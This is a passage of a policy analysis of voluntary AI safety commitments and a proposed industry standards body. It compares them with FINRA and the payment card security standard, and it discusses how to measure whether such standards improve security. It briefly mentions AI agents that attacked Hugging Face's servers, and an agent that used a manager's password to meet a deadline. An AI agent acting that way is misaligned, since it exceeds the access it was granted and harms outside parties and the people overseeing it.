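| 31 December 2026 | Set up a team inside the company to watch over the safety of its models |
| 31 December 2026 | Engage an auditor from outside the company |
| 31 December 2026 | Publish a roadmap, with dates, for its technical controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Adopt its own minimum standards for the controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Aim to convene a committee of independent directors to check compliance |

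These are the first parts of the accord that a company could visibly fail to meet, which is real progress from a text that relied on vague words like "robust". In January, outsiders will be able to see whether each company has announced a roadmap, and they can ask each company to name its auditor.

However, a company could meet all five deadlines before its auditor had checked anything. The auditors have no deadline for finishing, and the companies promise only to "aim" for the board meeting. Oddly, the companies are to hire auditors a month before they need to have minimum standards for those auditors to check. The standards are internal, so one company's minimum may be well below another's. *Frontier AI and Independent Evaluations* (Aswad, 2026) asks whether Anthropic's approach to independent evaluations will create meaningful oversight. The same question now applies to five more companies,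 each of which will choose its own auditor.

### "Morally binding"

According to Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, the White House announced no way of enforcing the commitments. Trump called them "morally binding" and praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing". He also told reporters that it was very hard for an outsider to get into the models because they are so complex. That claim is in tension with the third layer, under which an outsider is supposed to do roughly that.

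The deadlines haven't changed the accord's legal status. Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) quotes Semafor's description of the accord as "nonbinding". The task force can summon executives and embarrass them, which may matter to companies that sell to the government. But the director of national intelligence, who chairs it, has no power to fine an AI lab. The FTC can sue companies for deceiving customers, so a lab that falsely claimed to have hired an auditor would risk a lawsuit. It would be much harder to punish a lab for hiring a weak auditor, or for missing a deadline and admitting it.

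The signatories and the White House disagree about how much the accord settles. Basu reports that Amodei stressed it was only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks presented it as the companies "accepting responsibility" for safety. Zuckerberg also called it a start. Duball quotes Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, who argued that only strong legal liability, regulation and a change in the race between the labs would reduce the risks.

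The companies also agreed to meet regularly to update standards and best practices. The accord does not specify who may attend, how they will make decisions or whether they will publish the results. Three of the six companies were already considering a more formal arrangement.

### The planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI

In July 2026, Demis Hassabis, who runs Google's main AI laboratory, DeepMind, proposed a US body that would test the strongest AI models before companies released them. He expected industry to provide most of the money because the work would need world-class staff and a great deal of computing power. On 15 September, OpenAI said it was working on the idea with Anthropic and Google, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026).

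Nine days later, The Information, a technology news site, reported more details of the plan. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) summarises that report and later ones. The three labs hope to launch the body, tentatively named the "Standards Authority for Frontier AI", by the end of 2026 or early in 2027. It would set standards for testing models before release and for reporting safety incidents, and certify outside auditors.

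The labs' plan may already differ from Hassabis's proposal, which was for an organisation that did the testing itself. A body that sets standards for testing might leave the tests to the labs or to auditors they hire, which would be cheaper but would mean the body learned much less about the models first-hand. It is unclear from public reports which of these the labs intend.

The bigger change is that the labs now plan to go ahead without federal oversight of the body. They first wanted that oversight, but a draft executive order to provide it failed to win enough support inside the Trump administration. Gadinis (2026), in *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right*, argues for independent standard-setting and auditing over a regulator that the White House controls. This argument has some force, because a regulator under the president's direct control could be harder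 on a company whose chief executive had annoyed him, and Basu describes Amodei as a "MAGA bogeyman". But limiting the White House's control doesn't require removing government oversight altogether, as the labs' own model for the body shows.

Nobody has set out the authority's enforcement powers. It is also unclear whether it could delay a release or would publish its findings, and whether Meta, xAI or smaller developers would join. The chief executive of Cohere, a smaller developer, has already accused the leading American labs of forming a "cartel".

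### How FINRA gets its power

The labs have taken the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) as their model. FINRA is a private nonprofit that oversees more than 3,000 US brokerage firms and over 600,000 individual brokers, and its members' fees pay for most of its work. It is a self-regulatory organisation, an industry-run body that sets rules for its members and disciplines them, though FINRA's board has more governors from outside the industry than from inside it.

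FINRA's power comes mostly from federal law. In 1938, Congress allowed brokers to form associations to police their own members, supervised by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the government's markets regulator. FINRA's predecessor started the following year. Brokers could legally stay out until 1983, when Congress required nearly all those who deal with the public to join.

To change a rule, FINRA files the proposal with the SEC, which publishes it for comment. Major changes need the SEC's approval before they take effect, and the SEC can amend FINRA's rules itself. So a large brokerage firm that wants a weaker rule has to get it past a public agency as well as its fellow members.

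FINRA's staff inspect firms and can demand documents and testimony from them and their employees. Anyone who refuses risks a ban from the industry. If the staff find a violation and the firm doesn't settle, a hearing panel decides the case. The firm can appeal to a council within FINRA, then to the SEC, and then to a federal appeals court. Penalties range from fines and suspensions to expulsion, and an expelled firm generally can't lawfully keep dealing with the public as a broker.

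In *Alpine Securities v. FINRA* (2024), a federal appeals court stopped FINRA from expelling a firm through a fast-track procedure before the SEC had reviewed the decision. The court thought the firm was likely to show that the Constitution bars a private body from expelling a member without government review.

### FINRA's record

FINRA uses these powers regularly. It expelled 16 firms and barred 386 people in 2018, a busier year than most since, and imposed roughly $90 million in fines in 2023. Its largest penalty came in June 2021, when the trading app Robinhood agreed to pay a $57 million fine and about $12.6 million to customers over system outages, misleading information and poor checks on who could trade options.

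The best-known evidence on misconduct among the people FINRA oversees is less encouraging. *The Market for Financial Adviser Misconduct* (Egan, Matvos and Seru, 2019) used FINRA's public records on brokers to follow about 1.2 million financial advisers from 2005 to 2015. It counted events such as regulatory penalties, customer complaints that ended in a payment, and dismissals after allegations. About 7% of advisers had at least one such event on their record, and at some of the largest firms the share was above 15%.

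Roughly a third of the advisers with a record had offended more than once, and advisers with a past offence were five times as likely as the average adviser to commit a new one. About half lost their jobs after misconduct, but 44% of those found another job in the industry within a year, often at firms that already employed more people with records. Egan and colleagues conclude that firms punish misconduct, but that other firms partly undo the punishment by hiring the offenders.

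These findings don't show that FINRA fails to reduce misconduct. There is no comparable group of American brokers without a FINRA, and the researchers could count offenders only because brokers have to disclose these events. Some of the recorded complaints may also be weak ones that a firm paid to settle. The study does show that many people with a known record stay in business under a regulator with compulsory membership, legal powers and a public database. It would be surprising if a body with none of these did better at removing offenders, although it would have far fewer companies to watch.

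### What the planned authority would lack

| Power | FINRA | Standards Authority for Frontier AI, as reported |
|---|---|---|
| Membership | Federal law requires it of nearly all brokers who deal with the public | No law requires a lab to join |
| Rules | The SEC reviews them and must approve major changes | No government approval |
| Investigation | Can demand documents and testimony from members and their staff | Not set out; no legal power to compel |
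| Penalties | Fines, suspensions, bans and expulsion from the business | Not set out; expulsion would not stop a lab from operating |
| Appeals | An internal council, then the SEC, then a federal court | Not set out; no government review |

The labs could fill some of these gaps by contract. A membership agreement could oblige each lab to open its records to investigators, pay fines and accept an arbitrator's decision, and a court could enforce the agreement. But a member could resign when the terms became inconvenient, and a lab that resigned or that the authority expelled could release its next model immediately.

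The most important gap may be the power to investigate. METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack did not cover how well OpenAI's safeguards worked. On the day the Joint Commitment was signed, The New York Times reported, based on internal emails, that OpenAI executives had dismissed staff warnings about security months before the attack. FINRA's investigators could have demanded such emails from a broker and questioned the people who wrote them, but the planned authority would need OpenAI's consent to do the same, given at the time or in advance.

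Money would be a problem too. FINRA has thousands of member firms, so it can expel one and lose little in fees. If three labs founded the authority and paid for it equally, expelling one would cost it a third of its income. Fines would also have to be much larger than FINRA's. The $57 million FINRA fined Robinhood is about 0.2% of the $30 billion that OpenAI was reportedly trying to raise in September.

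Without a government supervisor, the authority might also have to be careful about punishing anyone through its members. In *Silver v. New York Stock Exchange* (1963), the exchange had ordered its members to cut their private telephone connections to a nonmember broker in Texas and had refused to tell him why. The Supreme Court held that this broke antitrust law, because nothing in the exchange's legal role as a self-regulator justified doing it without a hearing. If Google and its fellow members agreed to stop selling computing power to a developer that had failed their tests, an authority with no legal role would have even less justification.

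The authority's most useful function may be certifying auditors, because that requires no power over the labs. If large customers and insurers accepted audits only from certified firms, a lab would have a commercial reason to use one, and the authority could withdraw a careless auditor's certificate without having to discipline the lab that funds the authority. However, the six companies have promised to hire their auditors by 31 December, and the authority may not exist until 2027.

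## How can one tell whether a standard raises security or records existing practice?

Even if all six companies meet the Joint Commitment's deadlines, that won't by itself show that their agents have become more secure. If the rules only codify what a company already does, it can comply without changing anything. A standard's added effect is the difference between security with the standard and what security would have been without it.

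Political scientists have had the same problem with treaties. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, define the depth of an agreement as how far it requires countries to depart from what they would have done anyway. They imagine a school board member who counts wrong notes at concerts and finds that orchestras with few rehearsals make no more mistakes than the rest. She concludes that rehearsals are a waste of money, but those orchestras may have switched to easier pieces. High compliance can likewise mean the rules are easy to follow.

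### Codification and added effect can occur together

A standard that changes little at the companies that wrote it may still be useful, because it can change much more at later adopters. Suppose a standard for agents has 40 requirements. The frontier labs that wrote it already meet 36 of them, so for the labs it mostly records existing practice and can add at most four. A typical later adopter, such as the furniture maker, meets 18 before adoption and 34 afterwards, a gain of 16.

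These counts are only a rough guide, because requirements differ in importance. One of the labs' four missing requirements might be monitoring of internal experiments, which could matter more than all 16 of the furniture maker's improvements. The furniture maker might also have made some of those improvements without the standard. If other pressures, such as its bank being about to insist on separate logins for agents, would have brought it to 24 requirements anyway, the standard accounts for ten of the improvements rather than all 16.

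Without a standard, practice can also get worse. When Anthropic endorsed SB 53, a California law on safety disclosures by frontier labs, in September 2025, it wrote that the law would "formalize practices" that it and many other labs already followed. In December, Anthropic argued that the law also stops labs from quietly dropping these commitments as competition intensifies. In the example, if the labs would otherwise have slipped from 36 requirements to 30, a standard that holds them at 36 adds six, even though an observer would see no change.

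There is some evidence that companies have weakened their published safety commitments. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored the published safety policies of twelve AI companies against 65 criteria. xAI's February 2025 policy committed the company to having outsiders test its safeguards, but the August version dropped that commitment. Anthropic later removed its promise to pause unilaterally, though it explained the change. A company's practice may be stricter or looser than its published policy.

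The same scores suggest that a standard could improve even the leading labs without introducing new practices, if it combined the companies' best practices rather than keeping only the ones they share. The best company scored 34% and the median was 18%, but a company that adopted the best practices found among the twelve would score 54%.

The answer also depends on when one measures existing practice. Downs and colleagues cite research that describes the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty on chemicals that damage the ozone layer, as having "codified" cuts that polluters were already prepared to make, and add that most of the cuts came before countries ratified it. The early cuts are decent evidence of codification, but companies may also cut early because they expect a treaty. Similarly, a lab that improves its logs while helping to draft a logging requirement will appear to have always met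 the requirement. The fairest baseline is probably practice before the drafting began.

### Why comparing certified firms with the rest misleads

The obvious test is whether certified firms have fewer incidents than uncertified ones, but selection bias can distort this comparison because firms choose whether to seek certification. Careful firms may apply because they can pass with little extra work, which makes the certificate look more effective than it is. The bias can also make a certificate look less effective than it is, as when untrustworthy websites are especially keen to display a seal of approval.

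Firms often invest in security because they were recently attacked. *The Impact of Ransomware Attacks on Security Portfolios* (Hajizada, Itzhaki and colleagues, 2026) compared 102 American organisations that had disclosed ransomware attacks with 102 similar ones that had not. Between 2018 and 2022, the average number of security product categories in use, out of twelve, rose from 1.87 to 4.31 among the attacked organisations and from 2.01 to 3.59 among the others. Someone who looked only at the 2022 figures would see that the attacked organisations had more kinds of protection, and might conclude that the protection didn't work.

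The difference-in-differences method deals with part of this problem by comparing changes instead of levels. In an invented example, some firms adopt a standard and others don't, and researchers record the share of each group that has a security incident in the year before adoption and the year after.

| Group | Year before | Year after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certified firms | 2.5% | 2.0% | −0.5 points |
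| Other firms | 4.2% | 4.0% | −0.2 points |
| Gap between them | 1.7 points | 2.0 points | 0.3 points |

After certification, the certified firms' incident rate is 2.0%, half the other firms' 4.0%. But 1.7 points of that 2.0-point gap existed before any firm was certified. The other firms' rate fell by 0.2 points without the standard, and the method assumes that the certified firms' rate would have fallen by the same amount, to 2.3%. It actually fell to 2.0%, so the estimated effect of certification is 0.3 points. Among 1,000 certified firms, that is three incidents avoided in a year, rather than the 20 implied by the raw gap.

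The estimate is valid only if both groups would have changed by the same amount without the standard, an assumption economists call parallel trends. The assumption would fail if many firms sought certification after an unusually bad year, because their rate would probably have fallen anyway. Researchers can check whether the groups changed by similar amounts in earlier years. If they did, the assumption is more believable, but this doesn't prove it.

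They also have to decide whether "the same amount" means the same number of points or the same proportion. *What's Trending in Difference-in-Differences?* (2022), a review of the method, advises researchers to justify such choices of functional form. The other firms' rate fell by about 5% of its starting level. If the certified firms' rate would have fallen by the same proportion without the standard, it would have reached 2.38%, and the standard's effect would be nearly 0.4 points.

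*Do safety management system standards indicate safer operations?* (Viswanathan, Johnson and Toffel, 2024) found that American workplaces that sought certification to OHSAS 18001, a standard for managing health and safety, already had fewer injuries and illnesses than comparable workplaces. After matching similar workplaces and applying difference-in-differences, it estimated that certification cut cases by a further 20%. *A study of the effect of OHSAS 18001* did not confirm any effect in Iran, but it covered only six companies, three of them certified, so it could easily have missed an effect of that size.

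For cybersecurity, Gandal, Moore and colleagues used a different method in *Empirically Evaluating the Effect of Security Precautions on Cyber Incidents*, which draws on a survey of 993 Israeli firms. In the raw data, firms with more precautions reported more incidents. To separate the effect of precautions from firms' reactions to incidents, the researchers compared firms that had fully implemented government guidance with those that had not. The guidance was issued in 2017, well before the incidents in the survey. Estimated this way, more precautions led to fewer incidents. For the riskiest firms, adopting six basic measures, including software updates and two-factor login, cut the chance of an incident from 80% to 42%.

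That large effect is encouraging for any standard that gets lagging firms to take basic precautions, but it may be an overestimate. A firm that works through more than 140 pages of government guidance is probably careful in ways that the survey didn't record, and the estimated effect of the listed precautions includes some of the benefit of that care.

### Obstacles that remain

Even a well-designed comparison depends on firms noticing and reporting their incidents. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) contrasts the $16.6 billion in losses reported to the FBI in 2024 with an estimate of about $500 billion a year in global cybercrime damage. The larger figure is worldwide and includes spending on defence, so the two aren't directly comparable, but reported losses are clearly a small part of the total.

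Underreporting would matter less if it stayed constant, but a good standard should reduce it. Suppose 5% of certified firms have an incident each year and half of those firms notice, so the recorded rate is 2.5%. The standard then cuts the true rate to 4%, and its logging rules help 80% of the affected firms notice. The recorded rate rises to 3.2%, so the standard appears to have failed even though fewer firms had incidents. Agent standards are especially prone to this problem because so many of them ask for better records.

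Attackers can also move to easier targets, as card thieves did when fraud shifted towards online sales. If attackers hit three fewer firms in a group of 1,000 certified firms and three more in a group of 1,000 others, difference-in-differences shows a benefit of 0.6 percentage points, although the total number of incidents hasn't changed. This is less of a concern when the agent itself causes the harm, since an agent that uses a manager's password to meet a deadline isn't choosing which company to attack.

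A firm can also comply on paper, meeting the wording of a requirement without getting much protection from it. *Evidence-based cybersecurity policy?* (2024), a review of 18 studies, found that how a firm implements a control seems to matter more than whether it has the control. In a study of Microsoft accounts, requiring a second proof of identity at login cut the risk of compromise by 99%. But when an insurance broker compared eleven controls across whole organisations, the same measure was associated with the smallest reduction in claims. The firms may have applied it to only some accounts, or the broker's clients may have faced more skilled attackers.

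The review's conclusion that policies requiring specific controls are unlikely to reduce risk seems too strong. Few of its 18 studies could establish causes. In one of them, the Israeli study, firms only answered yes or no about whether they had each control, and the controls still appeared to help a lot. A more modest conclusion is that an auditor should test a control instead of asking whether it exists.

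Threats can change faster than a standard's text. According to *sec-certs* (2023), a study of security certification, a product's certificate is valid only for a fixed configuration, and researchers have found critical flaws even in products certified at high levels of assurance. An agent's configuration rarely stays fixed for long, because its developer may replace the model and its deployer may add tools. Once researchers have two years of incident data, they may be measuring a standard's effect on agents no longer in use.

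### Why consensus tends towards what members already do

A standards group that needs everyone's agreement has to satisfy its most reluctant member. If one lab tests its agents every three months, another every six and a third every twelve, all three can accept a requirement to test once a year without changing anything. The political scientist Arild Underdal called this the law of the least ambitious program.

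*The Limits of the Law of the Least Ambitious Program* (Hovi and Sprinz, 2006) describes the law's limits in international agreements. Under majority voting, two labs could outvote the slowest one, although the outvoted lab could then leave a voluntary group. If the old version of a standard stays in force when talks on a new one fail, a reluctant member can't return to having no rules by blocking a deal. The order of votes can also change the result, and Hovi and Sprinz point to cases where unanimity doesn't favour the least ambitious option.

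Members may even want a stricter rule than they currently follow, as long as it also binds their rivals. Anterola and colleagues describe this dynamic in the danger thresholds at which labs promise extra safeguards. If one lab sets a weaker threshold, the others come under pressure to match it, and a common minimum would relieve that pressure. A lab might be willing to delay its next model for a month of attack tests if its competitors had to do the same.

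However, a party to a deep agreement would be tempted to cheat. In an illustrative model of two countries that agree to cut tariffs, Downs and colleagues find that the threat of two periods of retaliation can sustain a 5% cut, but even permanent retaliation can't sustain a cut of more than about 37%. Deeper agreements offer larger benefits but need stronger punishment, so groups that can't punish cheating tend to write shallow ones. The treaties that cut nuclear and conventional forces at the end of the Cold War are exceptions. They were deep and had little enforcement, though the Soviet Union's collapse makes it hard to know how much they changed.

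For agents, this probably means that voluntary groups will do best with requirements that mainly protect the company that follows them, such as giving each agent its own account. They will probably do less well with requirements such as containing an experiment so that it can't attack somebody else's servers, because the lab pays for the precaution and much of the benefit goes to outsiders.

### Four questions for the precedents

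Older industry standards have records that agent standards lack, but those records are hard to compare. Some studies count certificates and others count injuries or stolen money. Four questions help to sort them:

- **Who adopted the standard?** If only careful firms joined, a low incident rate says little about the standard. It also matters whether the firms that most needed to improve joined at all.
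- **Who checked, and against what?** Flankova, Tashman and colleagues (2024), in *When Are Voluntary Environmental Programs More Effective?*, combined 103 studies of 23 programmes and found that the rigour of a programme's internal rules determined whether it improved its members' performance. For AI, even a strict auditor may have little to check against. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) notes that existing regulations contain few substantive standards and generally require companies only to have some kind of safety policy.
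- **What happened to violators?** A rule that costs members money needs a penalty larger than the gain from breaking it. If nobody ever failed, the rule may have been too easy or the checks too weak.
- **What did researchers measure?** A count of certificates shows adoption, and an audit score shows compliance. Only incidents or losses, compared with a credible estimate of what would have happened otherwise, show an added effect on security.

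## Did the payment card security standard reduce card theft?

The card companies' security standard probably reduced card theft, mainly by getting shops to delete data that thieves could use, but nobody seems to have measured by how much. There is much better evidence that another rule worked, which the card companies brought to the United States in 2015. It made whoever had not upgraded to chip cards pay for counterfeit fraud, and it required no audits.

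### One standard for five rival networks

A card network such as Visa or Mastercard passes payment messages between the bank that issued a customer's card and the acquiring bank, which handles the shop's card payments. The networks used to have separate security rules for shops. According to Verizon's *The history of PCI compliance*, Visa released the first version of the Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard (PCI DSS) in 2004, basing it on its earlier programmes. In 2006 Visa, Mastercard, American Express, Discover and JCB founded the PCI Security Standards Council to maintain a single standard.

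The Council's general manager, Robert Russo, told Congress in March 2009 that retailers had complained that meeting one network's rules didn't satisfy the others (House Committee on Homeland Security, *Do the Payment Card Industry Data Standards Reduce Cybercrime?*, 2010). The networks also had little reason to compete over these rules, because a thief who breaks into a shop's computers steals data from every brand of card.

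According to the PCI Security Standards Council, its five founders share ownership and governance equally. Merchants and banks can comment on drafts and sit on an advisory board.

The standard has 12 main requirements on matters such as firewalls, default passwords, encryption, access limits, logs and regular testing. By 2009 these contained more than 220 detailed requirements. Under the most important one, which covers storage, a shop must not keep the full contents of a card's magnetic stripe after a payment has gone through, and it must make any stored card number unreadable. This rule removes the data most worth stealing, since anyone with the stripe's contents could make a working copy of the card.

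### How the standard binds a shop

Suppose the furniture maker opens a showroom and wants to take cards. The standard reaches it through a chain of contracts:

1. Each network requires its acquiring banks to make sure that their merchants follow the standard.
2. The acquiring bank puts that duty into its contract with the furniture maker.
3. The furniture maker shows every year that it complies. A small merchant can certify itself, while a large one needs an assessor whom the Council has trained and approved. Scans for security holes take place at least every quarter.
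4. The bank reports the result to the network.
5. If the furniture maker doesn't comply, it can face fines or lose the right to take cards.

The Council plays no part in enforcement. The networks don't publish their fines, but *Weak Enforcement and Low Compliance in PCI DSS* (Park and Hastings, 2025) cites industry reports that put them at $5,000 to $100,000 a month.

Apart from a few US states whose laws refer to the standard, no government requires shops to follow it. A shop can refuse the contract, but then it can't take cards. Michael Jones, the chief information officer of the craft retailer Michaels, told the 2009 hearing that a company like his could not survive without accepting Visa.

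Visa also offered large American merchants $20 million in incentives to comply and, from October 2007, gave acquiring banks access to lower fees if their merchants complied. By March 2009, about 90% of large American merchants had validated their compliance, according to Visa's testimony to the House Committee on Homeland Security.

Enforcement is weakest at the acquiring bank, which has to police its own customers. Park and Hastings argue that banks hesitate to punish merchants for fear of losing them, and a study by a group of acquirers gives this some support. It covered 25 acquirers with 1.14 million merchants, about 15% of the US total. The study put compliance among the second-largest class of merchants at 69%, while Visa's figure was 88%. The consultant who ran the study told Digital Transactions, a trade magazine, that much of the difference came from what acquirers report, or over-report,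 to Visa. Only two respondents reported a fine after a breach, and the average was $18,500 per incident, according to Digital Transactions.

Park and Hastings conclude that stronger enforcement goes with higher compliance. They give the card standard a success rate of 32% and HIPAA, the American health privacy law, 92%. But they based the HIPAA figure on penalties, not on measured compliance. They divided the number of penalties (about 22) by the number of organisations (2.5 to 3 million), multiplied by 10,000 and subtracted the result from one. A regulator that never punished anyone would score 100% by this method, so the comparison can't show that punishment works.

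### How many firms stayed compliant

The longest record of compliance comes from Verizon, which sells compliance assessments and has published reports on them since 2010. In 2013, 11.1% of the companies in its data were fully compliant, up 3.6 percentage points from 2012, according to eWeek's *PCI DSS Compliance Is Low but Shows Improvement* (2014). The later figures are from Verizon's *2024 Payment Security Report* (2024).

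| Year | Firms with every control in place | Average share of controls missing |
|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 48.4% | 6.8% |
| 2016 | 55.4% | 5.8% |
| 2017 | 52.2% | 7.2% |
| 2018 | 36.7% | 7.2% |
| 2019 | 27.9% | 7.7% |
| 2020 | 43.4% | 4.0% |
| 2021 | 38.9% | 5.9% |
| 2022 | 32.4% | 3.2% |
| 2023 | 14.3% | 4.5% |

These numbers make compliance look worse than it was. They come from interim checks, which assessors carry out some months before the annual assessment, and nearly all the firms had passed an earlier assessment. A firm fails if a single control has lapsed. The share of fully compliant firms fell by about half from 2019 to 2023, but the average firm was missing fewer controls in 2023 than in 2019.

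The sample is also small and unrepresentative. The 2023 edition of the data came from six assessment companies and excludes merchants that certify themselves. Verizon counted 173 assessments in 2020, each covering 448 controls. If later assessments covered the same number, the control totals imply about 35 assessments in 2022 and 65 in 2023. The share of compliant firms therefore fell from 32.4% to 14.3% while their number went from roughly 11 to nine. Verizon thinks the extra work of moving to a new version of the standard caused part of the drop.

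In every year from 2014 to 2023, fewer firms fully met the requirement to test security regularly than any other requirement, and in 2023 fewer than half did. Firms find it easier to install a control than to keep checking that it works. This is discouraging for the security of AI agents, because their behaviour can change with each new model.

### Heartland, Hannaford and Target

Several companies suffered large thefts after passing their assessments. Heartland Payment Systems, which processed card payments for merchants, had validated its compliance before thieves planted software that read card data as it moved through the company's network. Visa then took Heartland off its list of compliant providers. The supermarket chain Hannaford learned on 27 February 2008 that criminals were using card numbers stolen from its network. It received its certificate of compliance the next day, while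 the intruders still had access to the network.

Target's finance chief testified that the retailer had passed an assessment under the payment card standard as recently as September 2013, Digital Transactions reported. In November and December, thieves stole about 40 million card numbers from Target, along with personal information on up to 70 million customers. The Congressional Research Service's *The Target and Other Financial Data Breaches* puts Target's reported costs at $248 million. That is far above the reported range of fines under the standard, so a large retailer already had a strong reason to avoid a breach, whatever its bank did.

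The Council argued that the companies in such cases must have fallen out of compliance. Russo testified that it had "never found a breached entity to have been in full compliance" at the time of the breach, and Visa gave similar testimony. Vijayan (2015) notes that the argument sounds circular but has some empirical support, because in preliminary results from Verizon, no breached company had been fully compliant.

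The strength of this evidence depends on how many firms would have been compliant anyway. According to Digital Transactions, 80% of firms failed Verizon's interim checks for its 2015 report. If compliance made no difference to breaches, about a fifth of breached firms should still have been compliant, and the chance of finding no compliant firms among 20 breached ones would be only about 1%. That would be good evidence for the standard if assessors and investigators judged compliance in the same way. But an assessor looks at a sample of sites and systems, whereas an investigator called in after a theft knows that something failed and searches until they find it. With more than 220 requirements to check, the investigator will nearly always find a lapse.

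The blogger Dissent (2010) reports in *Verizon PCI DSS Compliance Study* that an earlier Verizon study found breached organisations were 50% less likely to be compliant. This is more believable than "never", though it has the same problem.

Even if the Council is right, its argument doesn't help customers or business partners, who can see that a company was certified but not that it has since stopped complying. Russo compared an assessor to an insurance inspector who finds working smoke detectors in a house that burns down three months later, after the batteries have died. Representative Ben Ray Luján replied that nobody was checking the batteries in the card system.

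Heartland may also have exposed a gap in the standard. PCI DSS required encryption on public networks but not on private ones. Jones testified that encryption would have made the thieves' software useless. Russo answered that a company following the other requirements didn't need it, and that many merchants couldn't afford it. The subcommittee's chairwoman, Yvette Clarke, said that changes to the standard needed unanimous consent. If so, an expensive requirement would be hard to adopt, as the law of the least ambitious program would predict.

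### What studies of breaches measured

Clarke asked the witnesses for hard evidence that the standard had reduced breaches or fraud. Russo said the Council didn't keep statistics on breaches. In written answers he pointed out that card fraud rates were at historic lows, but the networks had also spent heavily on software that spots suspicious payments, so the low rates weren't due to the standard alone.

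The most direct comparison is a 2011 survey of 670 security practitioners by the Ponemon Institute, a research firm, and Imperva, a company that sells data security products. Among compliant organisations, 64% reported no breach of card data in the previous two years, compared with 38% of the others, according to eWeek's *PCI-DSS Compliance Helps Prevent Data Breaches Despite IT Doubts* (2011). The gap is large, but firms chose whether to comply, so other differences between them could explain it, and the survey relied on employees to report both compliance and breaches. Compliant organisations also had fewer breaches, or none, in 2009 and 2010 compared with earlier years, but this suggests the standard helped only if other firms improved by less. Imperva's *New Study Finds PCI DSS Compliant Companies Suffer Fewer Data Breaches* (2011) acknowledges that most of the practitioners doubted the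 standard had improved security.

Park and Hastings write that studies have shown that the standard reduces fraud. They cite a master's thesis and a book chapter on how to implement the standard, which is weak support for a rule that covers millions of merchants.

The standard's effect on card theft would be hard to estimate because breaches are rare. In the acquirers' study, only 119 of the 1.14 million merchants had a breach in a year, or about one in 9,600. A researcher who compared 10,000 compliant merchants with 10,000 others would expect about one breach in each group and could learn almost nothing. Banks and card networks have enough data for a better estimate, but they don't appear to have published one.

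The best argument that the standard itself reduced theft rests on its rule against storing certain card data. Joseph Majka, Visa's head of fraud investigations, testified that investigators no longer found breached companies holding three, four or five years of data they were prohibited from keeping. Thieves who got in could therefore steal less. Majka was an interested party, but he described a specific change that many merchants had little reason to make on their own.

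Retailers pointed out that other card rules worked against PCI DSS by requiring shops to keep card numbers to answer disputes over past payments. In 2007, the National Retail Federation proposed that shops keep only an approval code and a shortened receipt. It said that the card industry dismissed the idea without addressing its merits. The federation's witness called PCI DSS "little more than an elaborate patch" on an insecure payment system.

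Jones gave perhaps the fairest assessment at the hearing of how much the standard itself had improved security. He agreed that card data was safer than before PCI DSS, but added, "Would it be had PCI not been put in place? Probably." He had reason to play down a standard that cost his company money, but nobody at the hearing had figures to prove him wrong.

### The chip card liability shift

PCI DSS was meant to keep thieves from getting card data, while chip cards made much of that data less useful to them. A magnetic stripe gives the same information every time, so a copy works as well as the original. A chip produces a new code for each purchase, and a thief who records one code can't use it to make a working copy of the chip.

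The United States was slow to adopt chips. At a hearing in the U.S. House of Representatives (2014), a speaker said that the country had 47% of the world's card fraud losses but only 30% of the transactions. Visa had published a plan for the switch to chips in 2011, and the main incentive took effect on 1 October 2015.

Until then, the bank that issued a card generally paid when someone used a counterfeit of it in a shop. Under the new rule, the loss fell on whichever side, bank or shop, hadn't upgraded to chips. The furniture maker's showroom would pay if the customer had a chip card but the showroom could read only stripes, while the bank would pay if the showroom had a chip reader but the bank hadn't put a chip in the customer's card. The rule didn't require anyone to upgrade. It could also be applied without an assessor's visit, because the payment record showed whether the shop had read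 a chip.

Merchants adopted chip cards quickly by the standards of the payments industry. PYMNTS reported that the number of merchant locations accepting them rose from 392,000 before the shift to more than 3.5 million by March 2019, or about 75% of American storefronts. Some merchants were slow to switch, and major retailers sued Visa for not also requiring customers to enter a PIN, according to Finextra's *On first anniversary, US becomes Visa's largest chip card market*.

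Visa's *Chip technology helped reduce counterfeit fraud by 80 percent* (2019) reports that in-person counterfeit fraud at chip-enabled merchants had fallen by 80% by December 2018. In earlier figures, Visa (2017) counted a location as fully chip-enabled only if chip cards used in chip readers made up at least 75% of its in-person payment volume. The 80% figure is the most favorable measure because it leaves out other merchants, where thieves could still use counterfeit cards. A better guide to the effect is the fall in counterfeit fraud across all merchants, which was 48% according to PYMNTS.

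There was no group of American merchants outside the new rule to compare with, so some of the 48% drop may have other causes. Still, the drop was large, followed the change, and affected the kind of fraud that chips are designed to stop. Britain's payments association similarly reported that losses on card transactions fell by 67% between 2004 and 2007, after the move to chips.

Fraud elsewhere offset part of that drop. Counterfeit fraud affecting British customers rose by 46% between 2006 and 2007, because criminals used copied cards in countries that still relied on magnetic stripes. In the United States, thieves moved towards online shopping, where customers type in a card number and the chip offers no protection. Visa's 80% and 48% figures exclude online fraud, so they don't show how far card theft fell overall.

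### What an agent standard could copy

In September, as the labs discussed their standards body, PYMNTS's *AI Standards Push Can Borrow From the Payments Playbook* (2026) argued that payment standards succeed by turning broad questions of trust into testable technical requirements. The storage rule is a good example. A version for agents might forbid deployers from leaving reusable passwords where an agent can read them, and a tester could search for those passwords. Interim checks are worth copying too, since many firms in Verizon's figures stopped meeting at least one requirement between annual assessments.

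The contract chain would be harder to reproduce, because deployers don't all depend on one network. The labs and cloud companies come closest to filling that role, and they could make security a condition of using their models. But a deployer that disliked the terms could switch to a rival or run an open model on its own computers. Labs would also have a conflict of interest, as the acquiring banks did, because they would be policing their own paying customers. No such contract would have covered the agents that attacked Hugging Face, because OpenAI was running its own models.

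Payments by agents are an exception. Banks and card networks already handle the money, and they could check the signed mandates that Google has proposed. A liability rule could make the furniture maker pay for a false transfer if its agent sent no mandate, and make the bank pay if it ignored the mandate's limits. Both would then have a reason to start using mandates even without an audit.

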